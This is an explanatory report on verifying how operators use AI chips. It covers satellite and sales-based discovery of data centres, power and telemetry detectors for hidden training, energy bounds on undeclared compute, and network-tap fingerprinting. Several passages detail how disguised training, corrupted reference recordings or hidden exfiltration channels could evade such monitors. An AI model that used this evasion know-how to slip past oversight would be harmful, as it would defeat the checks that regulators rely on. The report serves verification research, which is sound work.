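# Fine-grained verification of AI development: what it would require and why it is hard

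## What finding large data centres shows, and what it leaves unknown

Verifying AI development means checking from outside whether a company or a state uses its AI chips in the way it claims. The field is young. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), large AI systems began to draw intense political attention in 2023, and only a handful of papers on verifying rules for them appeared between then and 2025. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, have had decades to refine their methods.

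Most proposals start with the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, so it has a physical footprint. Baker and colleagues judge that checking chip time intrudes less than checking electricity or algorithms, because electricity has many other uses and an algorithm fits on a memory stick.

The operator is the company or state that runs the chips (many papers call it the "prover"). The verifier is the outside party (a regulator, an auditor or another state) that checks the operator's claims. A workload is any job the chips carry out. Training, which includes later fine-tuning, is a workload that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a finished model to produce output. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

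A simple rule might ban undeclared training runs above 10^26 FLOP but allow inference. The Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. If chips sustain 40 per cent of that peak, which is an assumption, 10,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months. The largest site in *Data Centers*, a public catalogue kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. It has the capacity of about 1.475 million H100s and would reach the threshold in about one day. To check the rule, a verifier would therefore have to know where every cluster of roughly 10,000 or more chips is, and what the largest sites did on each day of the year.

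### How large sites come to light

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so large data centres can be identified by their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its team finds candidates through news reports, company announcements and other databases, and sometimes near a site already on the list. While studying a Meta campus, for example, the team came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres nearby. The team then uses satellite pictures to determine whether a building is a data centre. It looks for rows of fan-topped cooling units, a line of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation, since warehouses and factories rarely have all three. The team also uses air-quality permits, which list the number and power of the diesel generators. American operators normally need these permits because the generators pollute.

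Epoch AI estimates the size of a data centre from its cooling equipment. It counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat each unit can remove, and divides the total by an overhead factor to get the power available to the computing equipment. Dividing that power by the amount needed for one chip and its share of the server gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, the team saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. The method also works where no permits are online. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW, with computing capacity equal to that of 81,000 H100 chips.

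These estimates have wide margins. Epoch AI expects four in five of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook air-cooled condensers on a building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 GW, far too much for its size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, and one such building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

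Chip sales offer another way to find data centres, because very few firms make advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) argues that even a classified state programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels. Its draft treaty would combine chip tracking with satellite images and electricity data, and inspectors would visit any facility with an unusual power draw.

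### How far detection reaches

The smallest data centre that satellites can reliably reveal is commonly put at 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which bases it on thin evidence from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real boundary could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten add a physical argument: cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, and a smaller site can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. They acknowledge that a better search might find smaller sites.

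The conversion from megawatts to chips is also imprecise. Ten megawatts would power nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's.

Clymer's four small sites were misses, cases that a detector should flag but does not. Detectors also make false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted cases that a detector wrongly flags. Satellites do worse on false alarms than on misses. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite imagery is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, although infrared images may show that a site is running. For example, SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, advertised its product with a picture of a busy data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that belongs to a bitcoin-mining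 company. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10 GW, and their steady power draw resembles that of an AI cluster.

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's frontier chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The catalogue now lists 99 sites. An older figure of 15 per cent is still in circulation, and Koopmanschap and Barten apply it to a total of 20.2 million chips. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025)
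arrived at that figure by comparing 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, with roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. Neither percentage is a detection rate, because the team works mostly from the largest sites downwards and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. Many of the missing chips may be in buildings that nobody has looked up yet.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state could perhaps hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. Sales records can only partly narrow the search. By their count, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips have a known corporate owner, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Those totals come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an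 estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000. Some of those chips may well be in large, known data centres, but sales records don't show where they are. The search would become harder if dangerous models came to need less computation.

### What stays unknown at a known site

A verifier who knows a data centre's address still does not know what ran there, whether the operator's account is complete, which model resulted, what that model can do, or how people use it.

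Public data on ownership do not answer these questions. Most leading developers rent their chips, so the owner of a site is often a cloud company with many customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates how much capacity five leading developers use, but it combines research, training and inference. A rule that restricts training but not inference would require separating them. A prohibited training run could also be hard to detect at a large site. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 0.3 per cent of Colossus 2's yearly capacity. Epoch AI estimates that data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their rated power on average, and the run would be too small to pick out within that range.

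Baker and colleagues organise the problem around declarations. Operators report, confidentially, which large clusters they own and what they did with them, and the verifier then has to establish four things:

- the declared uses are accurate, so that the operator really ran what it reported;
- the declared uses comply with the rules;
- known sites have no large undeclared uses;
- no large undeclared sites exist.

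If all four hold, then no large violation took place. "Large" here means the amount of computation that thousands of high-end chips perform over several months. Satellite pictures and sales records mainly provide evidence about the last of the four. The open questions about a known site concern the other three.

| Question about a known site | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | A violation that looks the same from orbit |
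|---|---|---|
| What ran? | Declared uses are accurate | The operator reports inference and trains a model |
| Which model came out? | Declared uses are accurate | The operator trains one model and submits another for testing |
| Is the record complete? | No undeclared use of known sites | The operator reports 364 days truthfully and omits one |
| What can the model do? | Declared uses comply | An honestly declared model has a prohibited capability |
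| What is it for? | Declared uses comply, if the rule can express purpose | A model with approval for medical research helps to design a weapon |

The 10^26 rule involves only the upper three rows, since it sets no condition on a run once the operator has declared it. Rules that require safety tests before release also involve capability. Purpose fits the framework least well, because the framework handles rules stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. Baker and colleagues suggest that a limit on military AI might be restated as a limit on weapons data in training, but they concede that a narrow military model may need too little computation to count as large. They consider writing technical rules that achieve a political aim a separate and unsolved problem, because a run can stay below a FLOP limit and still produce a dangerous model.

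A declaration of this kind would contain a developer's most valuable secrets, including its model weights and training code. One partial answer is a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a record at a given time without revealing it. The operator hands over the fingerprint at once and keeps the record. If the verifier later examines the record under secure conditions, any alteration will show because the fingerprint will no longer match. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci's sample rules for the United States and China include a duty to give an independent body a commitment for every saved version of a model. A commitment does not prove that the record was true when the operator made it, or that no second record exists.

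### How good a check has to be

No available method catches every violation, but a method can deter violations without catching all of them. An operator that weighs the risks of cheating against the benefits will follow a rule when the probability of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from breaking it.

Suppose an undeclared training run is worth $500 million to a company, which keeps that benefit even if caught, and the penalty is $2 billion. Cheating becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent. If a monthly check has a 10 per cent chance of detecting an ongoing run, a one-month run carries an expected penalty of $200 million, so the company gains by cheating. Over three months, the chance of detection rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, and the expected penalty reaches $542 million, so the company does better to comply. The chance of detection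 is 41 per cent for a cluster that needs five months to finish the run, and at most 10 per cent for a site that can finish it in a day.

Repetition is also why Naci regards a cheat who must stay hidden as far easier to guard against, because random sampling has to succeed only once. The arithmetic holds only if each month's check is independent of the last. A trick that fools the verifier in January will quite possibly fool it in February too, and then three months of checking are worth little more than one. Combining different methods gives some protection, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) recommends it because one method can cover another's weaknesses.

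Extra verification methods help only where the regime is weak. A rational cheat picks the easiest way through, so Baker and colleagues put the detection probability of a whole regime at roughly that of its weakest subgoal. If a verifier has a 90 per cent chance of exposing a false declaration but a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, a rational cheat will use a hidden site and face roughly a 10 per cent chance of being caught. Small violations under several subgoals could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest lower thresholds within each subgoal, for example half the overall limit.

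A verifier can always detect more violations by flagging more workloads, but false alarms limit how many it can flag. If an operator runs 2,000 permitted workloads a month and the check wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, 20 will come under suspicion each month, while a real violation might occur only once in several years. An alarm therefore cannot lead straight to a penalty. Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and only later more intrusive measures or a temporary halt of the cluster. Refusing to cooperate would itself count as a breach, much as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

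### Companies, competitors and rival states

How strong the evidence must be depends on who is checking whom. A regulator that oversees a company in its own country has the easiest task. It can fine the company and, if the law allows, compel documents and testimony. It can often find a second set of records at a cloud provider, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing capacity. Baker and colleagues expect a cloud provider to notice violations on its own machines sooner than a distant verifier would. For such a regulator, a check with a 30 per cent chance of success may be enough.

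Rival companies that agree to restrain each other have no such powers. They would not let each other inspect their models, so they need an auditor that both trust, and the penalty depends on their contract and their reputations. If damages in the example above were $600 million instead of $2 billion, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 25 to 83 per cent.

Between rival states, deterrence can fail even when detection is certain, because a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret run may value it above any penalty that others could impose. Verification is still useful if it reveals the run early enough for the other side to respond before the advantage is real. The verifier also faces a much more capable opponent, which can direct its own companies, tamper with hardware and silence whistleblowers. Naci does not expect checks on total training FLOP, or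 on the ratio of training to inference, to be enough between rival states. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built verification hardware inside the data centres, and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run the checks without exposing secrets.

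## Reading a chip's activity from power draw and telemetry

A verifier who has found a large data centre next needs to know what its chips computed. Power draw is some of the least intrusive evidence. Every operation uses energy, so a chip's power draw rises and falls with its work, and a meter can record this without access to the operator's code, data or model weights. Engineers call this kind of physical trace a side channel. It could help show what kind of work ran and how much. Research in 2026 made good progress on identifying the kind of work, though mostly on single chips and in simulations. Power alone is much weaker evidence of how much work ran.

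### Why training leaves a trace

Training repeats the same cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In each iteration, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, work out how each weight should change, exchange their results and update the weights. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how this affects the electricity use of a large cluster. The chips draw high power while they compute and about 30 per cent less while they exchange results. An iteration takes about a second, and computation fills 55 to 80 per cent of it. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one before the next iteration starts, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together. The site's total electricity use therefore rises and falls regularly, once per iteration.

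Inference produces no such regular beat in power draw. A server that answers many users at once adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so the steps keep changing. Each new prompt also causes a short burst of computation, and prompts arrive at irregular times. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, power fluctuates more during inference than during training, but no single frequency stands out.

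Training and inference also differ on a single chip. Training includes a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forwards. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) concludes that training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. But a heavily loaded chip is not necessarily training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations without any training on an H100, and in 101 of them the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. A detector therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

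### Readings from inside the chip

The easiest readings to collect are telemetry, the chip's own measurements of its power, temperature, clock speed and utilisation. Rahman and Tajdari used nine such signals, including the amount of memory in use and the data traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Software can collect them once a second without slowing the chip, whereas a more detailed profiling tool from earlier work adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time.

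Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a data-centre chip one generation newer than the H100. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, to 30-second stretches of telemetry. On runs not used for fitting, it separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy and mistook 3.06 per cent of other work for training. When they fitted it to eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, it classified at least 99.4 per cent of ordinary work correctly. A verifier might therefore not need examples from every model of chip.

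Disguised training was harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between disguising the work and improving the detector, testing it each time on a family of disguises excluded from the fitting. Accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent across all twenty families, but was between 43 and 87 per cent against disguises designed with knowledge of the detector's inner workings. Detection returned to 100 per cent once the fitting included examples of the same disguise, so the result depends heavily on whether the verifier has anticipated the operator's method. Training spread across several chips was easier to recognise, with at least 99.6 per cent detected even when disguised, which is encouraging because large runs need many chips. However, no test used more than eight chips in one server, and none used custom low-level code.

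All these figures assume that nobody has falsified the readings. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can collect the telemetry, and a regulator has to trust the provider. An operator that owns its chips controls the software that reports the readings and could return false ones. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari say that the counters would have to resist tampering, the chip to sign its readings, and the monitoring software to prove that nobody had replaced it. They leave the design of such hardware to others.

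A meter outside the computer offers a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop machine to a smart plug and compared its readings with the chip's own over 49 workloads, finding a correlation of 0.88. During some disguised runs, other parts of the computer drew at least 100 W more than they did in ordinary AI work. The plug recorded this extra power, which the chip's telemetry did not include.

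### Meters that the verifier owns

A verifier that owns the sensor does not have to trust the telemetry a chip reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cables of one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The coil picks up the current's magnetic field without anyone cutting into the cables. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary workloads, taking ten million measurements a second. The chip ran inference and three forms of training on 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, plus 25 tasks unrelated to AI.

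The detector sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been fitted to. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights, apparently because memory speed limits that step and the chip does less arithmetic. Nearly all the signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second. Measuring 256 times less often reduced accuracy only from 97 to 95 per cent, so the verifier could use a slower instrument.

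Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The detector recognised at least 99 per cent of the recordings made under three disguises that were new to it, but only 48 to 88 per cent of those made under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

A weakness of the study is that its inference consisted only of processing prompts, not generating answers, which loads a chip differently. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later tested two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings from an H200. One flagged all of his prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of it, but missed one hidden training run completely. The 97 per cent accuracy reached in one laboratory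 did not carry over to another set of recordings from the same type of chip, though differences in Kimpson's equipment settings and model may explain part of the failure.

A verifier using such a probe does not need to trust the operator's software, but it must be sure that nobody has tampered with the probe, and it needs physical access to every chip it monitors. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably have to monitor continuously on site.

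A single meter on a whole building's power supply would be much less intrusive. Kimpson and colleagues studied this case with simulated power data, because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. They took their model of training from research on power grid stability and wrote their own model of inference.

A detector at this level has to find the beat even when it drifts. Faulty parts, overheating and congested networks can change the length of an iteration over seconds or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady beat but only 23 per cent of those with a moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar, which works in four steps:

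1. Divide a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, compute how far each frequency stands out from the typical level.
3. Find the path through the frames that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump from one frequency to another.
4. Flag the recording if the path's average score exceeds a threshold, which is set so that only 1 per cent of recordings with no major training run exceed it.

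The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at that 1 per cent false-alarm rate. A simple meter is enough, because it only has to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 per cent.

A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at a site that follows the rules. To reduce false alarms, Kimpson and colleagues combined the recordings' scores. Each recording raises or lowers a running total of the evidence, and the alarm sounds only when the total is high enough. They set the test to allow false alarms on 0.1 per cent of days and got three in 2,000 simulated days. At these rates, a compliant site would have a false alarm roughly once every two or three years.

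Combining recordings also helps against disguise. The most effective disguise in the simulations hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but the test still flagged 87 per cent of the disguised runs within a day. About one run in eight would have escaped the test however long the verifier watched. In a small experiment, training a model equally well under this disguise took 93 per cent more computation.

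The verifier needs to trust only its own meter and the recordings that set the threshold, but somebody must establish that those recordings come from periods without prohibited training. Activity other than training can also produce a beat. Kimpson and colleagues name large batches of offline inference and servers that only process prompts as possible sources of false alarms, and some chips' own power control produces a slow rhythm. Equipment that smooths a site's power for the grid could remove the beat before it reaches the meter, and the verifier would then need a meter closer to the chips. In the main simulations, a single run made up nine-tenths of the AI load, so the 96 per cent figure does not apply to a small run inside a very large site.

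### Recognising only declared work

The telemetry and current-probe detectors learn from examples of training, so they are weakest against disguises that nobody has anticipated. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe another approach, in which the verifier records the permitted work on the operator's own chips and later flags anything that looks different. Hidden training would then have to look like the declared work, rather than just unlike ordinary training. They expected classifying work by its power use to be difficult against a well-resourced state, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code.

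Kimpson tested this approach on one H200 with a small language model of 168 million parameters, recording 23.4 hours of current. The declared work consisted of processing prompts, generating answers and idling. He fitted an isolation forest, which scores a recording by how easily random divisions of the data separate it from the rest, only to declared work. He then set the threshold at the score that 5 per cent of a second set of declared recordings exceeded. The monitor scored overlapping five-second stretches and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches exceeded the threshold.

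On the test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes with a median delay of 3.0 seconds; the episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If the trials were independent, zero misses in 188 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The episodes used only one form of concealment, and nobody had adapted it to evade this detector. The scores were also close, with declared work between 0.39 and 0.68 and undeclared work between 0.66 and 0.71.

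An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip ran something undeclared. When Kimpson ran programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. The operator therefore has to declare every kind of work, including harmless kinds, and the verifier has to record each one. This may be manageable for a site that serves a few models, but it would be much harder for a cloud provider whose customers run any program they like. Kimpson did not test how the amount of recording grows with the variety of work.

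The recordings also have to cover several days. A monitor using a reference recorded in about four minutes flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days, and 11 per cent of the rest of the run the reference came from. Incomplete recordings are easy to notice. When Kimpson included only the generation of answers, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

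Corrupted recordings are more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can come to accept training as normal, even if training makes up only a small share of the recordings. It then misses hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work, so the absence of alarms is not evidence that the monitor works. The verifier can test the monitor with a workload known to be training. One faulty configuration flagged 0.17 per cent of known training, while the working version flagged 100 per cent. Kimpson found other faults that this test did not expose, because the known training was easier to recognise than the hidden training.

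Kimpson compares the difficulty to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors who compare a warhead with a template must first know that the template is genuine. Similarly, the verifier must be sure that the chip ran only declared work during the recording, which is what the method is supposed to establish later. The verifier could check this by having inspectors witness the recording or by using another method, such as re-running the declared work on trusted hardware.

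### Alarms from 100,000 chips

The rate in Kimpson's experiment, one false alarm in 8.8 hours, is low for one chip. If the same rate held across 100,000 chips, there would be about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each alarm took an inspector ten minutes, almost 1,900 inspectors would have to be at work day and night.

The true number could be very different, because 8.35 of the 8.8 hours were idle time, and the single alarm came while the chip was idle. The monitor watched declared inference for only 0.475 hours and raised no alarm, which Kimpson considers compatible with any rate up to about 6.3 alarms an hour. Across 100,000 busy chips, that means anywhere from none to 630,000 alarms an hour. Better data would not be expensive to collect. If 100 chips ran ordinary inference for 30 hours without a false alarm, the true rate would probably be below one per 1,000 chip-hours, though that could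 still mean up to 100 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips.

At such rates, no inspectorate could investigate each alarm separately, so software would have to combine them first. It could, for example, call for an investigation only when at least 1,000 chips are in alarm at once. By Kimpson's upper estimate, false alarms fill about 0.1 per cent of idle time, so among 100,000 idle chips about 100 would be in alarm at any moment. If 10,000 of those chips carried out a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a working monitor would be in alarm on all 10,000. The rule would easily separate the two cases, provided that false alarms occur independently. They may not, since a software update could change the power pattern of every chip at once. The rule would also miss runs on fewer than 1,000 chips.

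Another option is to collect evidence over a longer period, as Kimpson and colleagues did for site power. If a similar test achieved a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per chip per day, 100,000 chips would produce 100 false alarms a day instead of about 270,000. Nobody has shown that their test works on the current of single chips, but an automatic second check could handle 100 cases a day. The verifier could use network records to see whether the flagged chips had exchanged data as training requires, or re-run the declared work for that period. Inspectors would then deal only with the cases still unexplained.

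### How much computation ran

Detecting training does not show whether a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. At a site permitted to do small training runs, the verifier expects to see signs of training and needs to know how large the runs are. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become a more important feature for detectors, because no operator can update a model's weights without using it. But a power meter measures joules, and converting joules into operations is difficult. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much uncertainty the conversion leaves.

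Over any period, the energy that a chip uses has three parts:

E = a × D + b × H + O

- E is the total energy on the meter.
- D is the number of declared operations, and a is their average energy cost.
- H is the number of undeclared operations, and b is their average energy cost.
- O is the overhead, which includes leakage in the circuits, cooling and other power that does not go into computation.

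The verifier reads E from the meter and takes D from the declaration. It knows a, b and O only within a range, so the same reading fits more than one explanation. The chip may have done the declared work at a high energy cost, or at a lower cost with some undeclared work in addition. The largest amount of undeclared work that the reading cannot rule out is:

H = (Δa × D + ΔO) / b

Here Δa is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible energy use of a declared operation, ΔO is the same difference for the overhead, and b is the lowest plausible energy use of an undeclared operation. The uncertainty grows with the amount of declared work, because the energy used by each declared operation is uncertain. The time that declared work leaves free on the chip sets a second limit on undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues define β as the lower of the two limits divided by the number of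 declared-type operations the chip could perform at full speed in the same period. A β of 0.1 means the meter cannot rule out undeclared work equal to 10 per cent of declared capacity.

The ranges were measured on the A100, the predecessor of the H100. The energy used per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the number format. A 32-bit operation uses far more energy than an 8-bit one. If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so Δa is 1.09 picojoules. An undeclared operation used at least 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead was uncertain by 41.2 W. The A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

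The uncertainty is greatest when the declared work takes up 42 per cent of capacity. Uncertainty about that work's energy use then contributes 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51, or 0.90, and the overhead contributes 41.2 / (0.51 × 312), or 0.26, for a total β of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. In the worst case, a power meter cannot rule out undeclared work larger than the chip's whole declared capacity.

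That calculation sets every unknown to its least favourable value at once, and a real chip may not reach all of those values together. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran pairs of workloads that used the same energy, where one workload in each pair did additional work. The additional work reached 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information lowers the bound. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

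| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Upper bound on undeclared work, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much energy as two realistic AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

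The verifier cannot ensure all of these conditions. Re-running helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because voltage, and therefore energy use, changes with the clock. Kimpson and colleagues know of no way for a verifier to determine the clock speed today, and without it the bound stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might eventually provide the reading. The reduction from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption, based on two configurations of one model, about what kind of work an operator would hide. The calculation also assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran.

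The measurements come from the built-in energy counters of single A100s. A meter on the supply cable would also include losses in power conversion and cooling, which would widen the uncertainty. The researchers give no bound for a whole site, where an operator can spread the work across many chips.

Even the lowest bound would be useful mainly at smaller sites. Suppose 5.9 per cent of any site's capacity could go undetected and the chips ran at the H100's peak speed. Using only that capacity, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, while Colossus 2 would need about a week.

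## Keeping a complete record of what a cluster computes

An operator could declare a thousand workloads truthfully and leave out the one that breaks the rules. Re-running samples of the declared work would not expose this, because the omitted workload could never be among the samples. Power readings can only partly solve this problem, since some hidden work could still go undetected.

A verifier could build a complete record from outside the chips, by monitoring the cables that connect them, or from inside, by having each chip log its own work and sign the log. Nobody has yet built a full system of either type. Monitoring cables works only if someone guards the building, and signed logs are only as trustworthy as the chips that sign them.

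### Fingerprinting the traffic

Anyone who uses a cluster in secret still has to get instructions and data in and results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording everything that crosses the boundary of a data centre. A secret workload could still run, but its results could not leave without being recorded. The recording device is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, already uses dozens of taps to capture and timestamp trading traffic.

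The verifier must not read the traffic itself, because it contains customers' data and business secrets. Naci Cankaya also wrote *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. In his design, only fingerprints of the traffic leave the site:

1. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and computes a fingerprint of each group. It does not distinguish between a chat, a file and an engineer's login.
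2. The fingerprints leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the verifier and the operator both receive them and note the time.
3. The operator keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that says which fingerprints belong to which workload.
4. At any later date, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random.
5. The operator puts the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside its own facility. Computers there recompute the fingerprints and check that the declared workload really produces that traffic.

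The operator fails the challenge if the data are missing or do not match the fingerprint. It has to submit each fingerprint before anyone knows which ones the verifier will pick, so it cannot alter only the records that will be checked. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating operator would have to evade detection by programs that have not been written yet.

An example from Cankaya and colleagues shows how hidden traffic would be detected. A cluster sends two answers, one of 120 tokens (short pieces of text) and one of 70, with one token in each packet. If each fingerprint covers 150 packets, the first covers all of the 120-token answer and 30 tokens of the other, so the operator has to re-run both prompts to reproduce it. An extra packet of hidden data between the answers would change the fingerprint, and re-running the declared prompts would no longer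 reproduce it. The method therefore works only if re-running a prompt gives exactly the same output and the networking software splits that output into exactly the same packets. A software fault or a single flipped bit can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch would lead first to an investigation.

The number of random checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the amount of traffic. If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. Random checks are much less likely to catch a single transfer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips serving text at full speed would send out up to 1,260 petabytes a year. A secretly trained model of one terabyte would make up less than a millionth of that. If the operator labelled it as ordinary chat traffic, 3,200 checks would have about a 0.25 per cent chance of finding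 it, and a 95 per cent chance would take almost four million checks. The traffic estimate is deliberately high, because it allows about 200 bytes per token. With more compact packaging, the file would be a larger share of the traffic and easier to find. The system overview envisages automatic screening of millions of workloads a day, which would be enough if re-running them takes little compute.

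### Where the taps go

The cheapest place for a tap is the edge of the site, where prompts, answers and administrators' commands enter and leave. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, while taps on the links inside the building would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. The internal links carry training data, saved models and the intermediate results that chips exchange while working together. A verifier who could see that traffic could detect a secret training run while it was under way, without waiting for its results to leave the site.

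The internal links carry far too much data to record in full, so Cankaya suggests recording a random sample of links at any one time. Optical switches would move each tap from link to link in an order the operator cannot predict. Suppose the taps cover a new random 1 per cent of links every hour, and a hidden workload uses 100 links continuously. The workload would have a 37 per cent chance of escaping the taps in the first hour, but almost no chance of escaping them for a whole day. This assumes that the verifier recognises undeclared traffic when a tap records it. A short job on a few chips would usually escape the taps.

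Many of the shortest links are copper, and there is no simple way to split an electrical signal. A copper tap has to read the signal and send it on, which adds delay, and it requires cooperation from the makers of switches or signal boosters. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture such taps. Splitting an optical signal is simpler, but it leaves less light for the receiver, and the fastest links may not tolerate the loss.

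For inference, the verifier may not need to tap the internal links. It could draw the boundary around a pod of a few hundred chips, so that the heaviest traffic stays inside and the taps record mainly prompts, answers and files. A training run on 10,000 chips would not fit inside such a boundary, so the verifier would have to draw a larger one around the whole cluster or tap the internal links.

### Closing the other exits

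A record of the traffic on a cluster's cables is complete only if data cannot leave the cluster any other way. The system overview calls for continuous monitoring of the people who enter, the devices they touch, the cabling and the outside of the building. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio and acoustic signals, and filters would block signals sent through the power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting hidden channels to less than a few thousand bits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. Filters that meet today's standards for secret facilities are mostly assembled by hand in small numbers, so someone would first have to design versions that can be mass-produced.

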